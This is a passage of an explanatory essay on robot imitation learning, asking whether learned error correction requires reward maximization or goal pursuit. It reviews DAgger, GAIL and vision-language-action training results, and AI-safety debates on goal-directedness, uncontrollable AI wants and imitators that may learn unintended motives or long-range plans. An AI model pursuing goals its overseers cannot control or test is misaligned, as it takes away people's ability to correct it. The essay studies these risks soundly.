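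RLIF also worked with a human supervisor and a real robot arm. The arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimeters, reaching 100% success after six rounds, or about 20 minutes. It unfolded a cloth with 95% success after seven rounds.

Like GAIL, RLIF maximizes a reward, though not a task reward. The learner isn't penalized for a mistake that the supervisor overlooks. The scores also don't show whether a learner gets out of trouble or avoids it, and RLIF's reward favors avoiding it whenever trouble would lead the supervisor to take over.

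### What a task reward adds

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence that learns from demonstrations, human corrections and a task reward. The policy is a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

The reward is −1 for every step until the robot finishes, with a large extra penalty if it fails. A value function learns to predict the remaining total, which for a successful run is minus the number of steps left. An action is labeled good if the robot then makes enough progress compared with the value function's prediction, and bad otherwise. Human corrections are always labeled good. The policy then trains by imitation on all the data, with the label as an extra input. When the trained policy controls the robot, this input is always "good".

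Amin and colleagues argue that corrections alone are unlikely to fix everything, because takeovers disrupt the robot's work, vary in quality, and can't improve subtle features such as overall speed. In their view, corrections mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not have found by itself.

Training on the robot's own experience more than doubled successful completions per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Completions per hour depend on both speed and success rate. On a simpler task, folding only T-shirts and shorts, the robot trained without corrections, and completions per hour rose by 50% over two rounds. The success rate was already above 90% after the first round, so the second round mainly made the robot faster. In box assembly, most failures happened because the robot ran out of time, so the success rate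 also partly measured speed.

Training with a reward but no corrections also removed a specific mistake. The robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position from which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. The main experiments compare several ways of learning from the reward, but they don't include a policy that copied the same corrections without the reward, so they don't show how much the reward added to the corrections.

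In *PathTime-VLA*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a robot after each stage of training. Their policy predicts the path of the robot's hand separately from its timing, so the robot can learn to move faster without relearning where to go. The robot had to insert a peg, open a microwave, and put tape in a drawer and close it, with 20 trials per task.

| Training so far | Successes out of 60 | Peg | Microwave | Tape and drawer |
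|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 43 | 14.3 s | 30.3 s | 26.2 s |
| Corrections added | 57 | 17.7 s | 32.1 s | 23.4 s |
| Reward used to choose the speed | 55 | 9.4 s | 16.7 s | 16.4 s |
| Reward also used to improve the path | 58 | 9.1 s | 15.4 s | 14.2 s |

The times are averages over successful trials. Corrections produced almost all of the gain in success, and reward produced almost all of the gain in speed. However, only three failures remained after the corrections, so reward had little room to improve success further. The corrections also doubled the training trajectories from 30 to 60 per task, so part of their benefit could have come from having more data. Simply running the corrected policy three times as fast would not have worked as well as training with reward, because at that speed its successes with the tape and drawer fell from 19 to 5 out of 20.

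*Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) controls for the amount of data. On four tasks for robot hands, corrections led to higher success than the same number of additional demonstrations, whether the total was 250 or 300 episodes. A fifth task, rotating a marker within the hand, did not allow human corrections, so the robot went directly from demonstrations to reinforcement learning.

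Information about which actions are bad can also improve success. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) compared DAgger, the π∗0.6 method and a preference-based method called RPRO on four tasks for a two-armed robot, with three rounds of training and the same data budget for each method. RPRO had the highest success rate throughout. It trains the policy toward the better of two actions and away from the worse one, whereas DAgger trains only toward the expert's action and has no direct way to use the worse one.

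None of these comparisons measures recovery separately. Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measure it in *RePO-VLA* by causing a mistake and letting the robot continue. In simulation, they hold the gripper open for about a second just as the robot tries to grasp something. On a real robot, a person shifts an object, makes it slip or gets in the way.

Their policy receives a score as an extra input, much like the mark in π∗0.6. In the training data, successful runs and corrections score 1, and the actions that led to a mistake score 0. The early parts of failed runs score somewhere in between, depending on how closely the run resembles successful ones. At run time, the score is always set to 1. The most informative comparison is on folding a towel:

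| Training data | Success without disturbance | Success with disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations | 40% | 20% |
| Corrections added, without the mistakes before them | 40% | 20% |
| Full recordings with four times as much recovery data, no scores | 20% | 20% |
| The same recordings with scores | 70% | 70% |

The scores therefore seem to have helped the robot recover. But with about ten trials per condition, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 20% and 70% about 7% of the time. When both methods had twice the original recovery data, the π∗0.6 approach of learning from fixed recordings did about as well as the new method. Under disturbance, it succeeded in 60% of trials on average across two tasks, compared with 65% for the new method.

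Copying corrections could also improve recovery without any scores. In the water-pouring task, it raised the success rate under disturbance from 20% to 60%. With the original amount of recovery data, this simpler method averaged 37.5% over four tasks, compared with 30% for the version with scores. The towel comparison doesn't include a policy that copied only the corrections from the larger dataset. Such a policy would help show whether the scores do more than keep the robot from copying the mistakes.

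## Error correction, reward maximization and outcome pursuit as three different things

A robot that finishes folding a towel after someone has disturbed it has corrected an error, whether it trained on scores or only on corrections. "Error correction" describes what a system does, "reward maximization" how it was trained, and "outcome pursuit" why it chooses its actions. Evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the others.

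### A tendency to return

Alex Flint's 2020 definition of an *optimizing system* is a good starting point for error correction. Such a system tends to end up in a small *target set* of configurations when it starts anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley is an example, because it rolls back to the bottom after being pushed partway up the slope. A satellite doesn't qualify, because a push puts it into a different orbit and nothing brings it back.

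For a car in its lane, the target set could be all positions within ten centimeters of the center. The basin is every position from which the car returns to that set. A cloned policy may have a very small basin, which DAgger and noise injection are meant to enlarge. Under this definition, error correction is a matter of degree, because a car may recover from a gust of wind but not from ice or a computer fault.

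The definition applies to the whole system, including the road. On a gutter-shaped road, a car with its steering locked straight would also slide back to the middle, so the recovery would not be due to the policy. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Flint doesn't specify which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which is its environment. One way to find out what a policy contributes is to compare how the car moves with and without it.

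The observer also chooses the target set, so a policy that steers into the ditch from anywhere on the road fits the definition if the ditch is the target. For an imitator, the natural target is behavior about as good as the expert's.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) connected purpose with the correction of errors in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call behavior purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed toward a final condition. They are most interested in behavior guided by *negative feedback*, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the system does next.

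A torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose in this sense. A clock doesn't, even though its designer had one, because its hands aren't moving toward a final condition. A snake's strike at a frog has a goal but is too fast for feedback to guide it, much like a robot carrying out a long chunk of actions without using new observations.

A policy that steers by its distance from the center of the lane uses feedback but doesn't need a score or a forecast. Rosenblueth and colleagues treat prediction as a further step. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to, while a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is going to be. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the stone's path as well as the target's. This is closer to outcome pursuit than the cat's chase is, because the stone's path results from the thrower's own action.

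Feedback doesn't guarantee successful correction. If a machine overshoots its goal, the next correction can overshoot by more in the other direction, and the swings can grow until the machine misses the goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this with cerebellar disease, in which a patient's hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth.

### What reward does in training

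A procedure *maximizes reward*, in the narrow sense used here, if it lets a policy act, scores what happens, and changes the policy to raise the expected total score. DAgger minimizes a loss but doesn't maximize reward in this sense, because the loss for an action doesn't depend on what the action leads to.

GAIL does maximize reward. Kostrikov and colleagues contrast it with the generative adversarial networks that inspired it, where a gradient passed back through the discriminator indicates how the generator's output should change. GAIL's policy gets only a score for fooling the discriminator, and reinforcement learning maximizes that score.

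A policy trained with reward does not necessarily seek a high score. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reward mainly reinforces the computations that led to it. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. This strengthens responses such as reaching for trash when some is in view. Even if the robot later learns what the button does, training has not reinforced a tendency to press it.

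Turner calls a system a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A high score in training can't show that a system has this preference. If a learner gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for getting reward.

The essay concerns policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, including the TRPO steps that Ho and Ermon use in GAIL. Their trained walker doesn't contain the discriminator and would keep walking without it. By the end of training, the learned reward may no longer favor walking over anything else, since it fades as the learner comes to match the expert.

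People disagree about how widely Turner's argument applies. A forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments. Turner accepts that a system can maximize reward explicitly, and suggests that the key factor is probably how much it searches at run time.

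SAILOR is the clearest example of reward maximization among the imitators, because it searches for high-scoring plans whenever it acts. It therefore keeps maximizing reward after training, while the GAIL walker does so only during training.

### Wanting, judged from the outside

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares proposes a test of outcome pursuit based only on behavior. A system "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. Nobody would say an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start describing it as having a goal if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

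Soares argues that any system good at long, difficult tasks will have wants of this kind. Obstacles keep disrupting plans, so a system that changed its target at each one would rarely finish anything. A system also can't prepare a response to everything in advance. In a comment that another reader quotes in the discussion, he gives the example of chess, where a player has to work out its moves during the game because nobody could feasibly write down a reply to every possible sequence of moves.

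He adds that the outcome a system pursues may differ from the one it was trained for. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans invented birth control. Turner also uses evolution to argue that selecting for something doesn't necessarily produce a system that pursues it.

Paul Christiano objects in the comments that this definition is too weak to support the usual arguments about AI risk. A language model can suggest ways around obstacles to whatever outcome the user asks about. By Soares's definition, the model wants that outcome, but the user can change what it wants by typing a different prompt. Christiano says the risk arguments require more than adapting to obstacles, because they depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants.

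Another commenter replied that a definition of wanting shouldn't include the inability to control it. One could agree with Soares that success at long tasks goes with wanting, and ask separately how visible and controllable the wants are. Christiano thinks more powerful systems are more likely to want things, but he connects this with getting high reward in many different contexts rather than with long tasks. He expects such a system to want reward itself or something closely correlated with it. Turner considers wanting reward itself much less likely.

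Christiano's test of changing the request doesn't apply directly to a steering policy that takes no requests. The closest equivalent is to retrain the policy with labels from an expert who keeps to a different lane. The policy can't resist this, because ordinary supervised learning fits it to the new labels. Even if the policy wants to stay in its lane in Soares's sense, it doesn't want this in the sense that Christiano says the risk arguments require.

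### Whether a change in the effects would change the action

Kenton and colleagues instead define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow very effectively, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse standing between two squares on ice. It ends up in the square it chooses 75% of the time and slides into the other one 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 90% and on the left otherwise. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability

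0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. Now change the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will choose left.

Kenton and colleagues use a further experiment to distinguish an outcome that an agent pursues for its own sake from one that is only useful for something else. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it was interested in its position only as a way to get the cheese.

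The system must have some way to learn of the change. The mouse can learn of it from repeated trials, and a person can learn of it by being told. A thermostat can't learn of it either way, so if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room got cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* counts as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues treat the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

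The answer therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

### Five systems

The table applies these definitions to a thermostat and four imitators. The thermostat's entries in the last two columns come from Kenton and colleagues, and the other entries are inferences from how the methods work.

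| Finished system | Returns after a disturbance? | Did its training maximize reward? | Behaviorist want? | Adapts alone if its actions' effects change? | Adapts if retrained or redesigned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Weak | No | Yes, through its designers |
| DAgger driver | Often, near labeled states | No | To some degree | No | Yes, if the expert's labels change |
| DART grasper | Often, after small disturbances | No | To a lesser degree | No | Yes, if the expert's actions change |
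| GAIL walker | Plausibly, though its scores don't test this directly | Yes, with a learned reward | To some degree | No | Partly, through practice |
| SAILOR robot | Yes, in the published examples | Yes, with a learned reward | To some degree | Only if its world model changes | Probably, through practice |

No entry in the column on wanting is a clear "yes" because each depends on which obstacles one includes. A thermostat can keep a room warm when someone opens a window, but not when someone unplugs the heater. The blender that plugs itself in could handle being unplugged. The evidence that the DART grasper wants its outcome is weaker than the evidence for the DAgger driver only if the grasper's disturbances covered fewer kinds of mistake, which varies from task to task.

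### Reversing the steering

Kenton and colleagues' test can be applied to a car whose steering has been reversed, so that a command to turn left sends it right. None of the frozen policies would adapt before retraining. If the car drifted right, the policy would command a left turn, which would send the car farther right. What happens after retraining depends on the method. The outcomes below are inferences from the definitions and training procedures, not experimental results.

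A DAgger driver retrains on whatever labels the expert gives it. If the expert knows the steering is reversed, the new label for a car that has drifted right is "three degrees right", and the driver learns to get back. The old labels have to be removed because they contradict the new ones. If the expert doesn't know and keeps answering "left", the driver learns to steer off the road. Collecting more examples with these labels doesn't help, because nothing in its training checks whether the labeled actions work.

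A DART grasper also depends on the expert, but its expert is more likely to notice a wrong label. If the motors that move the gripper left and right are reversed, the person controlling the arm sees the gripper move the wrong way and soon switches to the opposite command, which becomes the new label. In DAgger, the expert may only be labeling images while the learner drives, so they don't directly feel the effect of a wrong label. In both cases, the learner changes because the expert's actions have changed.

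To some extent, GAIL can find the new actions by itself, because it practices and learns from the consequences. Suppose the old recordings show only an expert driving in the center of a straight road with the wheel straight, and never a return from the edge. A learner that practices with reversed steering can discover, without anyone labeling the new recovery, that commanding a right turn now brings it back from the right-hand edge and that expert-like states and actions follow.

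On a bend, however, the old recordings discourage the correct steering, because GAIL's discriminator scores the state and the action together. In the recordings of a left-hand bend, the car is in the center and the command is to turn left. After the reversal, staying in the center requires a command to turn right, and this combination doesn't match the expert's behavior.

Suppose each pair that matches the recordings earns 1, every other pair earns 0, and the discount is 0.9. If the bend lasts one step and is followed by a straight road, commanding a right turn is worth

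0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9.

Copying the recorded command earns 1 immediately, but takes the car out of the lane. If it spends the next two steps getting back, this is worth

1 + 0 + 0 + 0.729 + 0.656 + … ≈ 8.3.

The learner does better by staying in the lane. But if the bend never ends, staying in the lane requires an unexpert-like command at every step and earns nothing, whereas copying the recorded command earns at least 1. The learner now does better by steering out of the lane. (A real discriminator changes as the learner does, so the fixed rewards only illustrate the conflict.)

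A walker with reversed motors resembles the car on the endless bend, because almost every part of a stride requires motor commands. GAIL therefore can't be relied on to rediscover walking from the old recordings. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) reports that GAIL does badly when the environment differs considerably from the one in the demonstrations, and that it can't re-optimize its learned reward there. New recordings from an expert using the reversed motors would remove the conflict, but the expert would again be supplying much of the new behavior.

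Removing the actions from the comparison also resolves the conflict. Torabi and colleagues' version of GAIL compares pairs of successive states, so a car that follows the lane looks like the expert whichever commands keep it there. The learner must find those commands through practice. For this version, but not for ordinary GAIL, it is reasonable to predict that the learner would adapt to the reversal without new recordings.

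Fu and colleagues prove a related result about learned rewards. Suppose the true reward and the learned reward both depend only on the state, and the learned reward produces the best behavior in the training environment. Then, under a technical condition on how actions connect the states, the learned reward still produces the best behavior no matter how the effects of actions change. They also prove the converse, that a reward must depend only on the state if it produces the best behavior under every possible change. For example, rewarding the car for being in the center still works after the reversal, but rewarding it for turning left when it is on the right does not.

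Experiments with other changes to a learner's body or environment support the same conclusion. Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, found that a method using only the expert's states was particularly effective when the same actions had different effects for the expert and the learner, while standard imitation methods degraded. In *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning* (2019), the learner follows the expert's sequence of states and trains a separate model to find which of its own actions produces each change of state.

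Matching states is harder when the learner can't move as the expert did. The reversed car doesn't have this problem because it can still make every movement it could make before, but a walker with weaker motors may be unable to lift its leg as far in one step as the expert did. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) notes that matching the expert's transitions becomes difficult when some are impossible for the learner, and proposes looking for a reachable state close to the one the expert reached.

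SAILOR has a more direct way to adapt. Practice with reversed controls would correct its world model, and its search could then find that the opposite command leads back to expert-like states. The expert would not have to label anything. Two details of the method could still prevent this. The encoder includes the previous action when it produces the compressed state, so the learned reward may penalize commands that differ from the expert's. The search also works by adjusting the base policy's plan. Changing "three left" to "three right" takes a six-degree adjustment, which may be too large for the search to find until the base policy has been retrained.

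### Why the accounts disagree about the DAgger driver

By Soares's standard, a DAgger driver that returns to its lane from many positions, in different weather and after different disturbances, wants to some degree to be in the lane. The same driver, once trained, isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' standard, because it would keep giving the old steering commands after the reversal.

They disagree because they vary different things. A gust of wind moves the car but doesn't change how steering works, so the driver can handle it with a fixed rule from images to steering angles, as long as the rule gives a suitable angle for the new image. Reversing the steering makes the usual angle wrong without changing the first image, so the driver can't detect the reversal from that image.

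One could count reversed steering as another obstacle in Soares's test. The driver would fail at it, so its want would look weaker. The more such changes one includes, the closer the two accounts become. But a system can also pass Kenton and colleagues' test and do poorly on Soares's. For example, a mouse might switch sides whenever the ice changes but give up at the first low barrier between it and the cheese.

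The driving network is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, but the larger system that includes the expert and the retraining procedure can be. If the expert notices the reversal and relabels the images, this system adapts to the new effects of steering. Whether the network also acquires the expert's goal is a separate question.

Neither account fully captures outcome pursuit in the sense of choosing actions because of their expected results. A SAILOR robot with a frozen world model fails the reversed-steering test because it keeps predicting the old effects, but it still chooses its actions by predicting their results. With a correct world model, the search could start choosing different commands without any change to the reward. DAgger's design doesn't give the driver a separate component that could be corrected in this way.

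GAIL's training process, by contrast, can adapt to some changes in what actions do without having to predict where a particular action will lead. It adapts by making actions more likely when high scores have followed them.

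## The argument that recovery can be learned without outcome pursuit

The methods described so far suggest an argument that a system can learn to correct its errors without maximizing reward and without pursuing outcomes:

1. Dataset aggregation, noise injection and adversarial imitation teach learners to recover from mistakes.
2. Training with these methods uses no task reward.
3. So a learner can acquire recovery without training on a task reward.
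4. What a learner acquires without a task reward need not involve outcome pursuit.
5. So error correction can be separated from both reward maximization and outcome pursuit.

The first three steps concern training, and the fourth concerns how the trained policy produces its actions. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step.

### Recovery from which mistakes?

The kart that stopped falling off its track had learned to recover from its own mistakes, and the water-pouring robot coped better with disturbances after copying corrections. Many other experiments report only total scores, which don't measure recovery separately. For example, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) used imitation to produce about 40,000 small policies from larger experts, and found that DAgger did better than cloning, but measured only total reward.

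Copying demonstrations doesn't by itself make a robot robust. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the arm's starting pose for ten robot policies on a set of simulated tasks. A new pose puts the robot in an unfamiliar state, much as a mistake does, though it isn't itself a mistake. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, which learned from demonstrations, fell from 97.1% to 37.2%, and that of π₀ fell from 94.2% to 6.6%. The success rate of RIPT-VLA, which adds reinforcement learning on task success, fell about as much as OpenVLA-OFT's, from 97.5% to 36.7%, so a task reward doesn't guarantee this kind of robustness either. The first premise is safest for the kinds of off-course states that training covered.

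### Success filters as a hidden reward

GAIL fits the second premise as worded, but it maximizes a learned reward, so it can't support the part of the conclusion about reward maximization.

Another objection is that many imitation pipelines select their data by results. The shirt-hanging robot copied its own actions only from runs that succeeded. Training for language-model agents often starts with a similar filter. *Fisher-R1* (2026), on agents that test statistical hypotheses, discarded teacher runs that reached the wrong conclusion or failed other checks, keeping 3,851 of 4,611. In one of its setups, *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) trains a robot's planner only on successful episodes. A filter would affect corrections of a learner's mistakes in the same way, although these runs aren't corrections themselves.

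Suppose a driver turns left at a fork half the time. The left road leads to the destination in 90% of drives and the right road in 30%, so the driver arrives 60% of the time. Out of 100 drives, 45 arrive by the left road and 15 by the right. A learner that copies only these 60 drives turns left 75% of the time and also arrives 75% of the time. If it then copies only its own successful drives, it turns left 90% of the time and arrives 84% of the time.

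The filter has the effect of a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 for not arriving. When the drives are the learner's own, the match is close to exact. The basic policy gradient for this reward is

∇J(π) = E[R · ∇ log π(drive)],

where J is now the expected reward, R is 1 if the drive arrives and 0 otherwise, and log π(drive) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the learner's actions. Failed drives contribute nothing, so on average a small first step of copying the successful ones goes in the same direction as a step of reinforcement learning.

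The learner at the fork arrives more often than the driver it copied, because the filter added information about results that the driver's choices didn't contain. This also qualifies the claim in *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training language models, that an imitator can at best match its demonstrator.

Plain DAgger and DART neither learn a reward nor filter their data by outcome. DAgger keeps the labels from a lap that ends with the kart falling off the track, and DART keeps the expert's actions under disturbance whether or not the grasp worked. Task outcomes could still influence DAgger if an engineer chooses the best of its policies at the end by comparing how well they drive. Comparing how well the policies agree with the expert avoids this.

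Human-gated corrections support this argument less clearly. The update is pure imitation, but the person who decides when to take over usually recognizes a mistake by the outcome it is leading to.

### Has the reward moved into the expert?

The expert that the Mario learner imitated was a planner, and the experts for the walking robots had learned from a task reward. One could therefore object that these learners still relied on reward or outcomes, because the experts had already turned that information into labels. If, as *What Broke & Why* says, "imitation copies the answer key", someone or something must first have worked out the answers.

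The reply is that the third step is about the learner's training. A learner trained on labels from a reward-trained expert still doesn't receive the reward. The expert doesn't need to have learned from a reward either. A person labeled the images for the kart, and a hand-built controller would also have worked.

Suppose an engineer writes a controller that halves a car's distance from the center of the lane every second. A car that starts 40 centimeters off center moves to 20, then 10, then 5. The controller contains no reward and no forecast, and a learner could copy its corrections with DAgger.

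But the engineer chose this rule because it brings the car back. A controller that doubled the car's distance from the lane every second would be just as easy to copy, so something other than imitation has to make the labels point toward the lane. In these experiments, that was reward, planning, or a person who knew what would work.

The third step therefore holds as a claim about the learner, but not as a claim that recovery can arise without information about outcomes at any stage. This matters in practice because a learner without that information can't tell when the expert's labels have stopped working, as when the steering is reversed.

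### A policy with no room for forecasts

The fourth step is only that outcome pursuit *need not* occur, so one example is enough to support it, and the kart is a good one. Its policy multiplied the values of a small screen image by fixed weights and added the products to get a steering position. This calculation does not predict where the kart will go or compare the results of different actions, and the training used no reward or success filter.

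A thermostat corrects errors without pursuing outcomes in this sense. The kart shows that a system can also learn its corrections from examples.

The kart policy's limited capacity to forecast has little to do with the lack of a task reward. A linear policy trained by reinforcement learning would have no more capacity, while a large network trained only on labels might have plenty. The kart example therefore supports the fourth step as a possibility, but it doesn't show that training without a reward makes outcome pursuit unlikely.

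### A dispute about inherited goals

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) argues in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* that an intelligent system can choose actions without searching over them and rating their consequences. His previous essay, *Will humans build goal-directed agents?*, gives imitation learning as an example of a way to build an agent that isn't goal-directed.

In the comments on that earlier essay, Wei Dai objected that the expert being imitated may have goals. An imitator that works only in familiar situations seemed to him more like a tool than an agent. But it seemed to him that one that also works in new situations has to perform the same kind of computations as the expert, because he saw no other way for it to predict what a goal-directed expert would do there.

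Rohin Shah replied that people aren't entirely goal-directed, so an imitation of a person need not be either, and he thought this was enough to justify his claim. He also had the intuition that pursuing someone else's goal is different from having your own. If an assistant helps him pursue one goal and switches when he switches, it seems directed at "whatever goal Rohin has" and not at the original goal.

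The commenter ESRogs asked whether Shah meant the trained network alone or the network with its continuing training. ESRogs expected the network alone to keep pursuing the old goal after the person had moved on to a new one. Shah answered that he had been imagining something more like the system with continuing training, and that ESRogs's analysis of the network alone seemed right.

This answer limits how much Shah's second reply can support the fourth step, which has to hold for a finished policy. If a DAgger policy has acquired an aim from its expert, it still has that aim after it is frozen. Shah later treated the question as unsettled. In a comment on the 2019 essay, he distinguished systems that optimize a known goal, systems that are uncertain about a goal and learn about it from people, and systems that don't maximize any simple goal. He placed imitation learning in the second group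 and described its case as "not clear".

Another commenter pointed out that even if an imitator copies a person's goal, making it more capable should only make it better at reproducing what that person would do, whereas a more capable person gets better at achieving their aims.

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that a flexible model that prefers simple explanations should approximate the planning behind human decisions, but shouldn't be expected to match it exactly. For example, a person might plan only a limited number of steps ahead, while the model learns to plan without a limit. If every recorded choice plays out within the person's limit, the recordings fit both ways of planning. The author considers unlimited planning simpler, and so more likely to be what the model learns.

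The same essay lists reasons for doubt. The person may have relied on information the model lacks, in which case the model's solution may look very different. Small errors in the copy may be harmless, and a designer can restrict the model so that it can't plan. A model that acts on dangerous long-range plans is a bad imitation of a person and easy to recognize as one, but good imitation in the training data doesn't guarantee good imitation elsewhere, which is the problem DAgger was designed to address.

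### When inferring an aim helps to predict labels

Supervised learning reinforces whatever helps a model predict the expert's labels. In lane-keeping, the rule "steer against the offset" predicts nearly all of them, so representing the expert's goal would do little to improve the model's predictions.

Finding routes is different. In a town with 100 junctions and 200 roads, for example, the expert can set out from any junction for any other. A learner that stores a separate answer for each pair of start and destination needs 100 × 99 = 9,900 answers. A learner that infers that the expert takes the shortest route needs only the 200 roads and a way to search them. It can also predict the expert's choice for pairs it has never seen.

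More recovery data need not lead a learner to infer an aim. DAgger and noise injection could make that inference more likely, because they add labels from many unusual positions that all lead back to the same place, but a simple feedback rule may explain these labels just as well.

Training may not teach a network to infer the aim, even when doing so would help. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained networks on correct routes, without a reward, to write out a route through a small graph. The input names the destination, and only one of the two paths from the starting point leads there.

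Networks trained with the usual objective of predicting the next step chose the right path only 50% of the time, even after 500,000 examples. After the first step, each point on the route has only one way forward. During training, the network is given the previous correct point, so it can predict most of the route by following the only available connection, and it never learns how to choose the first step.

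Networks trained to also predict the step after next reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples. In a simplified version of the network, the first layer focused on the destination and the second found the point leading to it, so the network worked backward. In use, the networks still wrote one step at a time, so the difference in accuracy came entirely from training.

These results fit Wei Dai's objection well. The network that ignored the destination couldn't handle new graphs, and the one that could handle them had learned to use the destination. Training without a reward is therefore compatible with something close to outcome pursuit. Training a network to predict only the next step doesn't always prevent this. On graphs that branch at every point, where the shortcut doesn't work, networks trained that way also began to find the right routes.

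### What robots and language models do

Recent experiments mostly suggest that robots rely on stored responses. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025), He, Liu and colleagues trained a diffusion policy on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different place. When they put the cup between these places, the robot repeated one of the nearby movements almost exactly instead of blending them. Even when they showed it pictures of a cat and a dog, it produced a movement from the training data.

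They then built a policy that explicitly looks up the most similar training image and repeats the movement recorded with it. On fairly small datasets, this policy performed about as well as the diffusion policy and took less than 1% of the computing time. It can still respond to feedback because it searches for a new match after each sequence of movements. If the demonstrations included corrections, it could repeat those too, and so recover from some mistakes without representing any goal.

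Fei and colleagues tested whether policies follow a changed goal. For example, a policy that had learned to pick up the alphabet soup was told to pick up the tomato sauce in the same scene. Success dropped almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task. With no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as usual on one group of tasks. The scene was evidently enough to identify the task, so training had done little to make the policy use the instruction.

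Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, changed the effect of the robot's movements by making objects heavier than usual. Six policies handled objects such as a mug full of coffee, and either the instruction or the camera image indicated the added weight. Success fell, and most of the policies lifted the objects much as they had before. Those that changed how they lifted were responding to the new wording or the altered image rather than to the weight. People lift heavier objects more slowly, but none of the policies did. One limitation is that every object in the simulated training had the same density, so the demonstrations never showed how the expert would handle two objects of the same size but different weights.

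These tests can't fully determine whether a policy has a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system may have a goal but fail because it lacks the ability to achieve it. For example, a robot might represent "get the sauce" and still be unable to find the sauce. The paper therefore recommends examining a system's internal activity as well as its behavior.

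In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) tested whether a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, plans ahead. They count the model as planning if it already represents a later word and this representation affects the words it writes before that one. In one programming task, the model had to sort pairs of values by the second value, which requires a "1" near the end of the line. It already represented the "1" while writing an earlier comma. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model closed the bracket instead, the "1" never appeared, and the program failed its test.

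On other tasks the model improvised, and it sometimes switched between planning and improvising within an answer. The base version, trained only to predict text, also planned, though less effectively, so later training as an assistant seems to have refined an ability that text prediction had already produced. Planning a word is a modest form of outcome pursuit, but it shows that imitation can produce some foresight without a task reward.

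Finding a forecast inside a policy wouldn't be conclusive either. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) describes imitators that first predict a future y from the history h and then an action a that fits it:

q(y, a | h) = q_F(y | h) · q_I(a | h, y).

The first factor doesn't depend on which action is being considered. Such a driver predicts that the car will be back in the center, then produces the steering that usually goes with that outcome. It never compares what would happen after steering left with what would happen after steering right. A policy that makes no forecast could assign the same probabilities to its actions, so an observer couldn't always tell the two apart by watching them drive.

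### One set of demonstrations, several aims

Even a learner that infers an aim may infer the wrong one, because the same demonstrations can fit several aims. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues first trained one language model on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a concern for affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. They then trained both models on the same statements of those preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterward, the first model preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transportation, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

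*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier training can easily change which motive a model learns from demonstrations. The demonstrations showed choices of trading ships that were recommended both by profit and by a charter of rules. When the two later conflicted, models with earlier training on the charter followed it 90% of the time, and those with earlier training on profit chose profit 92% of the time.

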